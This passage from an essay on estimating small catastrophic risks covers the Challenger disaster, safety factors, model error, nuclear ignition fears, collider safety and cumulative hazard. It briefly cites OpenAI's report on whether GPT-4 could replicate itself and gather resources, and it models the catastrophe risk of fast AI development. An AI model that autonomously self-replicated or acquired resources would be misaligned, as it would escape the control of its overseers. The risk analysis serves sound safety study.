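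The officials had measured the margin but left out the uncertainty, which the reliability index also requires. Erosion varied from flight to flight and joint to joint for reasons that nobody understood, so nobody could rule out three times as much erosion on the next flight. NASA's mathematical model of the erosion relied on a curve that engineers had fitted to data from a similar material, and some of the data points were at twice the value on the curve. Feynman concluded that this scatter alone made twice the predicted erosion quite possible. The strength of the gas jet was also unpredictable, because it depended on holes in the putty around the joint. In addition, a ring could leak without eroding all the way through.

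Feynman found the same thing in the shuttle's main engines. Originally, NASA meant to certify an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had each run twice as long without failure. Turbine blades in a fuel pump then began to crack, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. The original rule would have set the limit at half that, about 690 seconds, but NASA set it at 1,375. Later experiments produced cracks at 1,150. Some at NASA then argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman allowed that this might be safe if cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but he doubted that anyone knew they did. He thought NASA had loosened the original criteria because engineers could not work fast enough to meet them on schedule.

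NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while the working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

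The shuttle flew 135 times and was lost twice, about once in 68 flights. The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million on the managers' figure and 39 percent on the engineers'. Two accidents are too few to establish the true risk, which also changed over time. NASA later found that the shuttle had become ten times safer than on its first flight in 1981, collectSPACE reported. But the improvement was not steady, as the risk could also rise when the agency traded safety margin for performance, NASA's safety staff found in *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013).

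### How damage came to look normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan first thought the Challenger launch was a typical case of managers breaking the rules. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* says she changed her mind after reading the commission's documents in the National Archives. NASA had a clear procedure for deciding whether to launch, and had followed it. After each flight, engineers looked at the damage and tried to fix the cause. Because the shuttle kept coming back, the fixes seemed to work, and NASA came to regard the O-ring problem as an acceptable risk. In a 1996 book, Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of departures from one's own standards the normalization of deviance.

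Vaughan and Feynman agree that NASA relied too much on past success, but they describe the people involved differently. Feynman compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. According to a passage that the consultancy Aerossurance quotes, Vaughan found that nobody had been playing Russian roulette and that some apparent rule-breaking, such as the use of formal waivers, followed NASA's rules. I think this is compatible with Feynman's point about the logic, because people can analyze the results carefully after every flight and still draw the wrong conclusion from its success.

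*Big Bang, Low Bar*, by the philosopher Huw Price (2023), describes the Challenger disaster as a case of managers overruling explicit warnings. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster manufacturer Thiokol, had predicted a catastrophe with loss of life in a memo written six months before the launch. The day before the launch, he and his colleagues argued for hours against flying in the cold. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay, but gave way when NASA officials objected.

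Vaughan's account helps explain why the warning failed, since damaged seals had become familiar after so many safe returns, but it is a weaker defence of the decision to launch. The engineers advised against launching below 53°F, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F. They could not persuade NASA because they had too little data on cold launches. But a lack of data increases the uncertainty and lowers the reliability index, so it was a reason to wait. The 24 safe flights before Challenger were also weak evidence of safety, because even with a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 79 percent.

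### How thick should a margin be?

Larger margins add expense, weight and delay. A thicker casing makes a rocket heavier, so it can carry less, and a company that refuses to come near any threshold may never launch. Engineers therefore often look for the design with the lowest total cost, which is the cost of building it plus the probability of failure times the cost of failure. In Duke University's example, total cost is lowest at an index of 2.7, where the design fails about 0.35 percent of the time. Adding margin beyond that point costs more than the extra safety is worth.

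Professional standards use the same reasoning. Where a collapse would have large consequences, the Joint Committee on Structural Safety's *Target Reliability* recommends a yearly failure probability of about 1 in a million if safety is cheap, but accepts 1 in 10,000 if it is expensive. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, criticises the European building code because its target varies with the consequences of failure but not with the cost of preventing it. The code's standard target is a reliability index of 3.8 over 50 years, which is a failure probability of about 8 in 100,000.

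How much margin a large stake justifies depends heavily on how likely large errors are. Suppose each standard deviation of margin gives up 1 unit of value. If errors are normally distributed and the stake is 20,000 units, a margin of 4.2 standard deviations minimizes expected loss. Making the stake a thousand times larger, 20 million, raises the best margin by only a third, to 5.6. Under the Student t distribution, the same change raises it from about 11 to about 60. People who disagree about whether very thick margins are wasteful or essential may agree about the stake but disagree about how often large errors occur.

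Traditional safety factors are rules of thumb rather than the results of calculations like these. The rocket engine at 80 bar has a safety factor of 100/80, or 1.25, whether the combined uncertainty is 5 bar or 10, although the larger uncertainty makes the risk 700 times greater. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) compares such factors to the rule that a driver should stay three seconds behind the car in front. Two seconds would leave too little time for slow reactions and four would be more than enough, but nobody chose three by maximising expected value. Toxicologists similarly take a dose that did animals no observable harm, commonly divide it by 10 because humans may be more sensitive, and by 10 again to protect the most sensitive people.

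Such rules can leave the margin too thick in one place and too thin in another. Simiu and Smith traced American practice on wind loads to a 1913 monograph, which allowed designers to raise the permitted stress by half because the strongest winds are rare and brief. They reported that structural members under wind load appeared considerably less reliable than others in calculations, but they could not say whether the difference was real. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that the probability of failure should replace the safety factor altogether. The Challenger accident gives this view some support, since NASA had resisted probabilistic risk analysis beforehand, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989).

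Hansson defends safety factors because they also cover dangers that nobody can assign a probability to. Engineers use them to guard against higher loads and weaker materials than expected, which statistics can partly describe, but also against faulty theories, unknown ways to fail and human error. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that the two methods complement each other, with probabilities most useful for setting priorities and comparing safety measures. This seems right, though a margin absorbs errors only up to its own size. The engineers Thorburn and MacArthur warn that too much attention to safety factors hides the greatest danger to the public, gross error in design or construction.

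Hansson argues that a calculated probability should not settle a safety decision, and gives the example of a shipbuilder with plans for an unsinkable ship. The calculated chance of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars for each life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and an error would be disastrous. But the same argument could justify any precaution at any price, unless the engineer also considers how likely the calculation is to be wrong.

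## How far can an estimate of a tiny risk be trusted?

Hansson's shipbuilder needs a way to include his doubts about the calculation in his decision. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) offers a formula for this. When an expert puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure is the probability of the catastrophe if her argument is sound. The decision-maker needs the overall probability, which has to allow for the possibility that the argument might contain a model error, meaning an unnoticed flaw in the theory, data or calculation.

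### Adding the chance of a mistake

Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in a billion. Its argument looks solid, with only a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only 1 in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound adds just under 1 in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million. The total is therefore about 1 in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

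This correction can easily reverse a decision. If the step gains 1 unit and the stake is 20 million, the expected loss is 0.02 at the reported risk and 20 at the corrected risk.

The correction matters mainly for very small estimates. If the report had put the risk at 10 percent, the same doubts would hardly change it. Doubt pushes a very small estimate up, as Ord and colleagues note, because almost any other probability is higher than one in a billion. (For the same reason, doubt would lower an estimate of 99.9999 percent.)

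How far up it goes depends on two numbers, and both are hard to estimate:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

### How often experts make mistakes

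There is some evidence about the first number. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a large medical database, but Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues estimated in 2007 that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower limit on serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, in which about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though lives depend on it. Risk analysts are probably better at arithmetic and have more time, but Ord and colleagues doubt that they are many orders of magnitude better, and suggest 1 in 1,000 as a reasonable error rate for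 a simple calculation.

An estimate can be wrong even when its arithmetic is correct, because the model or the theory behind it may be mistaken. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the rate at which the Earth loses heat to estimate that it was 20 to 40 million years old. His calculation left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered. For more than 30 years, biologists believed that humans have 48 chromosomes, when they have 46.

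Extremely small probabilities often come from treating an uncertain number as if it were known. Suppose 100 million people vote, each with an independent 50.1 percent chance of choosing the same candidate. The chance of an exact tie is then about 1 in 10^91. At exactly 50 percent, it is about 1 in 12,500. Nobody can predict an election that precisely. If the candidate's expected share is equally likely to be anything from 45 to 55 percent, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 10 million, which is much closer to the estimate Parfit used for a deciding vote.

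For the formula, we need to know how often a flaw in a safety report hides a real danger, and there are no statistics on that. The evidence above is less direct, because a retracted paper has a serious flaw but its conclusion may still be true. Two cases from the history of nuclear weapons show how much the consequences of a flaw can differ.

### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In 1942 a small group of physicists at Berkeley was discussing how to build a hydrogen bomb. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) dates the meeting to July and lists Edward Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski among those present. In a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that Teller came in one day and asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If the bomb's heat started this reaction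 and it produced enough heat to keep going, it might spread through the whole atmosphere.

Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took the idea that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere seriously enough to visit his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton drove him to a lake where they could talk in secret, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Meanwhile, Bethe did the calculation and found the reaction incredibly unlikely. He said this quickly convinced Teller, and then Oppenheimer when he returned. Before the Trinity test of July 1945, the first explosion of an atomic bomb, Enrico Fermi offered bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe took this as a joke to relieve the tension, and said he had worried only that the bomb might fizzle.

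In a report of August 1946, Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin examined whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. A reaction in air can spread only if it produces energy faster than the hot air radiates it away. Because they did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei react, they deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming far more reactions than they thought likely. Even so, they found that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction produced it at every temperature. At the highest temperatures the ratio of loss to production fell to about 1.6, which is lower than the safety factor of a bridge. But a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to billions of degrees to reach that point, which was far beyond any bomb then planned.

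Exaggerating the reaction rate protects against getting that rate wrong, but not against leaving another reaction out of the analysis. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller acknowledged a distant possibility of "some other less simple mode of burning", and ended by saying that the complexity of their argument and the lack of experiments made further work "highly desirable".

The report came 13 months after the Trinity test, although Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, tells the story as though the physicists wrote its last sentence first and carried out the test anyway. Their case for safety was no stronger in 1945. Teller told Fermi in October of that year that the risks had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Häggström compares the report's last sentence with OpenAI's 2023 technical report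 on GPT-4, in which OpenAI wrote that the model was probably not yet able to replicate on its own and gather resources, but that further research was needed.

### Three in a million

Popular accounts often give the estimated chance of igniting the atmosphere as three in a million. The number comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Buck wrote that about three in a million was the highest chance Compton would accept without stopping the project, and that calculation put the chance slightly lower. In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley cited the figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as a reason for concern. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

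Bethe rejected all of this. He replied to Dudley that "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", and said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. He also thought Compton had never seen the calculations. Quite possibly nobody ever calculated a probability of three in a million, because Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared energy gains with energy losses, and it is hard to see how anyone could have got that figure from such a comparison.

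If Compton did set such a limit, it was not cautious. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone meant about 7,000 expected deaths, even without counting future generations.

Bethe was right about the physics. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, repeated the analysis with better methods and found that no bomb could ignite the air or the oceans. Even if the sea contained twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as it does, igniting it would take a bomb of 20 million megatons. But an expert who calls something impossible means that it is impossible if her argument is sound. Ord and colleagues point out that someone who cannot be sure the argument is sound can accept this and still give the event a probability above zero.

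### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*, an early account, gives press figures of 4 to 6 megatons expected and about 14 released.

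The designers wrongly assumed that lithium-7, an isotope in the bomb's fuel, would contribute almost nothing, so they left its breakdown out of their model. It did break down, and Ord and colleagues report that it supplied most of the energy. The designers made this mistake even though they understood the theory involved and knew that an error could have very serious consequences. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had said they could not exclude this kind of mistake.

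Still, Castle Bravo does not show that the ignition argument was equally fragile. A yield two to four times the prediction was a disaster because people were living or fishing just outside the expected danger zone. A fourfold error about the bomb's energy would not have changed the ignition argument's conclusion, because the bomb fell short of the danger by a factor of millions. An argument for safety can survive large mistakes if its margin is wide enough, so it helps to ask how wrong it would have to be for the danger to be real.

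### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

Physicists faced similar questions about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN. These machines smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Critics named three ways a collision might end the world. It might shift space into a lower energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. It might create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that converts ordinary nuclei into more of itself. Or it might create a tiny black hole that slowly consumes the Earth.

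The standard reply is that cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can reach, without destroying it. But whatever a cosmic ray creates on the Moon flies off at great speed, while a head-on collision in a collider may leave something almost at rest, with more time to react with the matter around it.

Dar, De Rújula and a colleague tried to close this gap in 1999. They considered cosmic rays colliding with each other in open space. Any strangelets from those collisions would slow down and end up inside new stars, which would explode. They used the number of exploding stars astronomers observe to calculate that RHIC's risk was less than 2 in a billion per year.

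The physicist Adrian Kent argued that such a limit is not reassuring enough by itself. Over ten years it permits a risk of 2 in 100 million, which with 6 billion people alive means up to 120 expected deaths. Few laboratories would get permission for an experiment with that expected death toll. The true risk could be far below the limit, and the physicists had theoretical reasons to think so. But then the reassurance depends largely on the theory, so the assessment has to include how reliable the theory is. Kent also found mistakes in how different versions of the paper stated the probabilities.

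Ord and colleagues add that the argument takes about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the stated yearly risk.

Giddings and Mangano answered the worry about black holes in 2008 with three arguments, each of which applies if the ones before it fail. Several physical theories predict that a tiny black hole would evaporate almost at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep its electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have made charged black holes too, and the Earth would have stopped them, so the Earth's survival would show that they are harmless. If black holes were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also consume white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to catch the black holes that cosmic rays create. Astronomers see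 many such stars that are far older than this would allow.

If each argument had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong and the chances were independent, all three would be wrong only once in a billion times. But the arguments are not fully independent, since the same two people wrote them and all rely on some of the same physics. A 1-in-10,000 chance of a mistake that undermines all three would matter far more than the one in a billion. Even so, this kind of safety case is much better than a single chain of 30 steps, where any one mistake may ruin the result.

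*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano has spoken of a probability below 1 in 10^40. That number is not a sound basis for a decision. It might be correct if the physics is right, but the paper also argues that the chance that some part of the physics is wrong is vastly greater.

Ord and colleagues concluded that the safety report should not settle whether the LHC was safe. They supposed that the public would accept at most 1,000 deaths in expectation, which is equivalent to a chance of about 1 in 6.5 million of killing all 6.5 billion people. If the chance of a flaw in the report's argument were 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a further argument. This seems too pessimistic to me. Even if the safety argument failed, we would still know that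 a collider would have to produce something nobody has ever observed, with exactly the properties needed to destroy a planet. A chance well below 0.15 percent seems reasonable, though I would not defend one as low as one in a trillion.

### What a safe record proves

The LHC began colliding protons at high energy in 2010, and nothing terrible has happened. People in a race often appeal to such a record, and there is a simple rule for how much it proves. If the per-step risk is p and the steps are independent, the chance of n steps without a catastrophe is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still compatible with the record at the usual 95 percent level, set this equal to 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is close to

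p = 3/n.

A hundred safe steps in a row rule out a per-step risk above about 3 percent, in the sense that any higher risk would make such a record less than 5 percent likely. By the same standard, a thousand safe steps rule out a risk above 0.3 percent, and the 24 safe shuttle flights before Challenger ruled out only a risk above about 12 percent. If a step gains 1 and puts 20,000 at stake, a competitor who relied on the record alone would need about 60,000 safe steps to show that the next one is worth taking.

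The rule gives an upper limit, and the true risk may be much lower. Someone who understands why a machine is safe does not need 60,000 trials, but she is then relying on an argument, and the formula for model error applies to that argument.

The rule also assumes that every step is alike. This is usually false in a race, because each competitor is trying to do something that nobody has done before. A hundred safe tests of small bombs are weak evidence about how a bomb with a different fuel will behave, as Castle Bravo showed. Changing the unit of counting does not help either. The LHC has produced so many collisions that the upper limit on the risk per collision is tiny, but each further year adds an enormous number more. A safe record of any length is compatible with a 95 percent chance of catastrophe over another period of the same length.

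Competitors can learn more from smaller accidents than from the absence of a catastrophe. Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether a risk model correctly predicts how often such accidents occur. If a model predicts one minor leak in every 1,000 tests but ten occur in the first 100, it is almost certainly wrong. Its estimate of the chance of a major explosion then deserves little trust, even if nothing has exploded.

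### Survivors and their luck

For a catastrophe that would kill everyone, a safe record may be even weaker evidence of safety than 3/n suggests. Suppose two universes each have 1,000 inhabited planets. In one, every planet is safe. In the other, 999 planets are destroyed, leaving no one to report it, and one survives by luck. The people on the surviving planet see the same unbroken record of safety as everyone in the safe universe. If they concluded from it that their planet was safe, they would be badly wrong.

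The Earth's survival is only weak evidence that high-energy particle collisions are harmless, because we could not have observed anything else. This is called an observer selection effect. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, five years after the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) began running, that the argument from cosmic rays had overlooked it.

Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the problem by considering when the Earth formed. If catastrophes were common in the universe, few regions would last long, so most observers should be on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that catastrophes are rare. Combining this with the earlier analysis, they put the risk from accelerators below 1 in a trillion per year. As Ord and colleagues note, this limit depends on a model of planet formation and on a disputed kind of reasoning, so it could be wrong too.

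Not everyone agrees that survivors learn so little. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a man who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and finds that all of them have missed. He would be dead if they had hit him, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Philosophers have not settled how far this applies to whole planets. Until they do, it is safer to look for evidence that could have turned out badly and left us alive to see it. The white dwarfs in Giddings and Mangano's argument are a good example, because we would still be here to notice if black holes had destroyed them.

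The effect is also much weaker for most of the dangers in a race, because people would survive to record them. The ordinary 3/n rule applies to rocket explosions, for example, and even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors.

### Can doubt inflate any risk?

Doubt about a model adds to the risk of a step only if there is some reason to think that the step makes the catastrophe more likely. Ord and colleagues consider dropping a pencil. Dropping it might destroy the world, but so might holding on to it, and the two possibilities cancel out, as they did for Pascal's mugger. So the fact that every argument could be flawed does not by itself mean that no risk is ever small enough to accept.

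The formula also limits the effect of a possible flaw, which can never add more to the risk than the chance that it exists and usually adds much less. In a lottery, for example, the organisers may have made a mistake about the odds, but that would hardly make your ticket more likely to win. Your chance of winning therefore stays at about one in many millions, even if you seriously doubt the organisers.

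That leaves the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which is the easiest number to make up. The Reflective Altruism post *Epistemics (Part 10)* criticises writers who give an implausible claim a probability of, say, 1 percent without much new evidence and then rely on the enormous stakes to justify their conclusion. It holds that such probabilities need extensive argument. This is a fair demand, and it applies to both sides. Someone who proposes one in a thousand should be able to describe how the catastrophe might happen, and someone who proposes one in a trillion should be able to explain how they could know the chance is that small. Price adds that rough expert judgements are often all we have, and that we cannot avoid using them when doing nothing is one of the options.

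Ord and colleagues accept that their argument for model error could itself contain an error. In their example, there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and the reported risk of one in a billion should stand. The remaining 10 percent chance that the true risk is one in a million still gives an overall risk of about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure.

The best way to reduce the doubt is to have other people check the argument, preferably with different methods. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team try to estimate the risk objectively and another try to show there is a danger, with each criticising the other's work. In the earlier example, with a gain of 1 and a stake of 20 million, the possibility of a flaw made the step not worth taking. Suppose there is a second, fully independent argument that the step is safe, with the same 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed.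 The chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the expected loss falls from 20 units to about 0.04. The step now has a net expected gain of about 0.96 units, so the check was worth doing if the competitor lost less than that by carrying it out, including any loss from waiting.

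## How fast does a small risk add up over many steps?

Even an accurate per-step risk describes only one test, launch or training run. Most races take many steps, and the competitors have to survive all of them. The cumulative risk is the probability that the catastrophe happens at least once during the race.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

Simply adding up the per-step risks cannot be right, because 20,000 steps at 1 in 10,000 would come to 200 percent. It is easier to start from the chance that nothing goes wrong. If the steps are independent, so that the outcome of one does not affect the chances of another, the chances of surviving each one multiply. As in the 3/n rule for safe records, n steps with a per-step risk of p all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The cumulative risk is the rest:

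1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 1 in 10,000, the risk grows like this:

| Steps | Sum of the per-step risks, n × p | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 300% | 95% |

The sum n × p is a good approximation of the chance of a catastrophe as long as it is small. It is always slightly too high, because it counts a course twice if two of its steps would have gone wrong. With 10,000 steps at a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step, the sum is 1, but 37 percent of competitors would still get through. The chance of a catastrophe reaches 50 percent after about 6,930 steps.

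A competitor can also use the approximation to set a limit for each step. Someone who plans 1,000 steps and wants a cumulative risk of at most 1 percent has to keep the risk of each step to about 1 in 100,000 or less.

Here n is the number of exposures to the danger, which may be far larger than the number of days or launches. If one of Parfit's imaginary reactors has 1,000 components, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing each day, it has 365,000 exposures a year and a cumulative risk of about 31 percent for the year.

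### Hazard over time

Some dangers do not come in separate steps. A store of old explosives, for example, may blow up at any moment. For such cases analysts use the hazard rate, which is the rate at which the catastrophe arrives per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. Over a very short period, the chance of catastrophe is the hazard rate multiplied by the length of the period. Multiplying the chances of surviving a great many short periods gives e^(−H), where e is about 2.718 and H is the hazard rate summed over time. The cumulative risk is therefore

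1 − e^(−H).

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month that lasts a year. H is then 0.12, and the cumulative risk is about 11 percent. H can be greater than 1 because it is not a probability. A cumulative risk of 75 percent, for example, corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

The cumulative risk depends only on the total hazard, not on how it is spread across the months. Eleven months with no hazard followed by one with a hazard of 0.12 are as dangerous as twelve months with a hazard of 0.01 each.

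### One hidden danger behind many steps

The formula for independent steps would have badly overstated the risk that repeated atomic bomb tests would ignite the atmosphere. Whether a given kind of bomb can ignite the air depends on the physics of nitrogen, so the answer is the same for every bomb of that kind. Suppose that in 1945 there was a 1-in-10,000 chance that the first bomb would ignite the air. If it could, the first test would have destroyed the world; otherwise, no later test of the same bomb would. The cumulative risk of 1,000 such tests was therefore still 1 in 10,000, whereas the formula gives 9.5 percent. After a safe first test, repeating it added nothing to this risk, although a much hotter bomb would have needed a new assessment.

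This is a common-cause risk, a risk that many steps share because one hidden fact makes all of them safe or all of them dangerous. Usually the first safe step settles less than it did here. Suppose there is a 1-in-100 chance that a rocket has a hidden design flaw, and a rocket with the flaw has a 1-in-100 chance of exploding on each launch. A rocket without it never explodes. The risk on the first launch is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000, the same as in the earlier table, but it adds up very differently:

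| Launches | Cumulative risk if independent | Cumulative risk with a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.0% |

The cumulative risk cannot exceed 1 percent, because that is the chance that the flaw exists. Each safe launch is evidence that there is no flaw. After 100 safe launches, the chance of a flaw falls to about 0.4 percent, and the risk on the next launch is about 1 in 27,000.

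Someone who knows only that the next launch has a 1-in-10,000 risk cannot work out the risk of a thousand launches. She also has to know how much of the risk comes from bad luck on the day, such as a lightning strike, and how much from something common to every launch.

For the same individual failure rates, shared causes make a series of steps safer but a set of backups less reliable, because any one failure in the series leads to ruin, while the backups are useless only if all of them fail. The three arguments that black holes from a collider are harmless are an example of such backups.

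### When the danger grows

A safe start means much less if later steps are more dangerous. Suppose the risk is one in a million on the first step and doubles with every step after that. The first ten steps together carry a risk of about 0.1 percent and the first fifteen about 3 percent, so nearly everyone gets that far. The next five carry a risk of 72 percent. Even after a long safe record, the next step is more dangerous than all the earlier ones combined.

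*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a course of this kind, from when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the course lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. The 75 percent figure is a judgement from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range. Gan also assumes that three quarters of the total hazard comes in about the last three months.

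On those numbers, the chance of a catastrophe in the first 15 months is 29 percent. A developer who got through them safely would still face a 65 percent chance of catastrophe in the last three. If the total risk were 25 percent, Gan's lower case, and equally concentrated at the end, the figures would be 7 percent and 19 percent. The late concentration is an assumption, not a measurement. But if the danger does increase with capability and progress speeds up, most of it will come late, when competitors have their longest safe record.

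### A danger that shrinks fast enough

If the hazard falls, even an endless course can be fairly safe. Suppose the risk is p on the first step, and each later step has r times the risk of the one before, where r is less than 1. The sum of all the risks is

p + pr + pr² + pr³ + …

Call this sum s. Multiplying it by r gives the same series without its first term, so s − rs = p, and

s = p / (1 − r).

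The cumulative risk is lower than the sum, for the reason given above. If the first step has a risk of 1 in 1,000 and the risk falls by a tenth with each step, r is 0.9 and the sum is 0.001/0.1, or 1 percent. A competitor could continue forever and have a more than 99 percent chance of never having a catastrophe. If the risk instead stayed at 1 in 1,000, the chance of a catastrophe would reach 63 percent within the first 1,000 steps and approach certainty after that.

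The cumulative risk depends heavily on how fast the risk per step falls. If it falls by 1 percent per step instead of 10, the risks at each step add up to 10 percent. If it falls by 0.1 percent per step, they add up to 1, and the cumulative risk is about 63 percent. The risk per step must also keep falling for the cumulative risk to stay low. Suppose it drops by a tenth each time until it reaches 1 in 100,000 and then stays there, perhaps because some human error can't be eliminated. The next 100,000 steps then carry a 63 percent risk.

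The sum of the risks can grow without limit even if the risk falls at every step. This happens if the risk is 1 in 1,000 on the first step, 1 in 2,000 on the second, 1 in 3,000 on the third, and so on. But the sum grows so slowly that it is only 1.4 percent after a million steps. For a course of realistic length, the size of the sum matters more than whether it would eventually become infinite.

Competitors can lower the risk of each step by fixing the faults they find, as NASA did during the shuttle programme. But later steps in a race are usually more ambitious than earlier ones, which may raise the risk faster than fixes lower it.

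### Danger per advance and danger per month

Whether to count steps or months depends on where the danger comes from. Step hazard is the danger that each advance brings, however long the advance takes. State hazard is the danger from each month spent in a risky condition, even with no further advances. The distinction appears to come from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, although the EA Forum's entry on it notes some earlier mentions. The entry's example of a state hazard is an asteroid impact, which is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because there is one more year in which it could happen. Igniting the atmosphere with the first atomic bomb was a step hazard, since waiting another year to test it would not by itself have changed the chance. A firm that pauses above the safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's race model faces a state hazard.

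Gan's two papers combine both kinds in one formula:

hazard rate = (h + k × v) × e^(−S).

Here h is the state hazard per month at the present level of capability, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and v is the speed in units of capability per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards as it grows. If nobody learns anything, S stays at zero and the last factor is 1.

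Suppose developers have one unit of capability to gain and there is no learning. Let the state hazard h be 0.01 a month and the step hazard k be 0.12 per unit of capability. If developers advance at half the speed, the step hazard is half as large each month but lasts twice as many months, so its total is still 0.12. The state hazard stays at 0.01 a month, so its total doubles.

| Time taken | Total step hazard | Total state hazard | Cumulative risk |
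|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.12 | 0.06 | 16% |
| 12 months | 0.12 | 0.12 | 21% |
| 24 months | 0.12 | 0.24 | 30% |

So slowing down without learning anything makes the course more dangerous. A complete pause stops the step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard continues.

Learning can make the slower course safer. If both hazards halve every three months, the cumulative risk is 6.3 percent for the 24-month course and 7.8 percent for the 12-month course. If the hazards halve only once a year, the slower course is still more dangerous, at 17.7 percent against 15.9. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research at the usual level reduces the later hazard to about 36 percent of what it would have been, but that number follows from the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides.

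### How likely is an accidental nuclear war?

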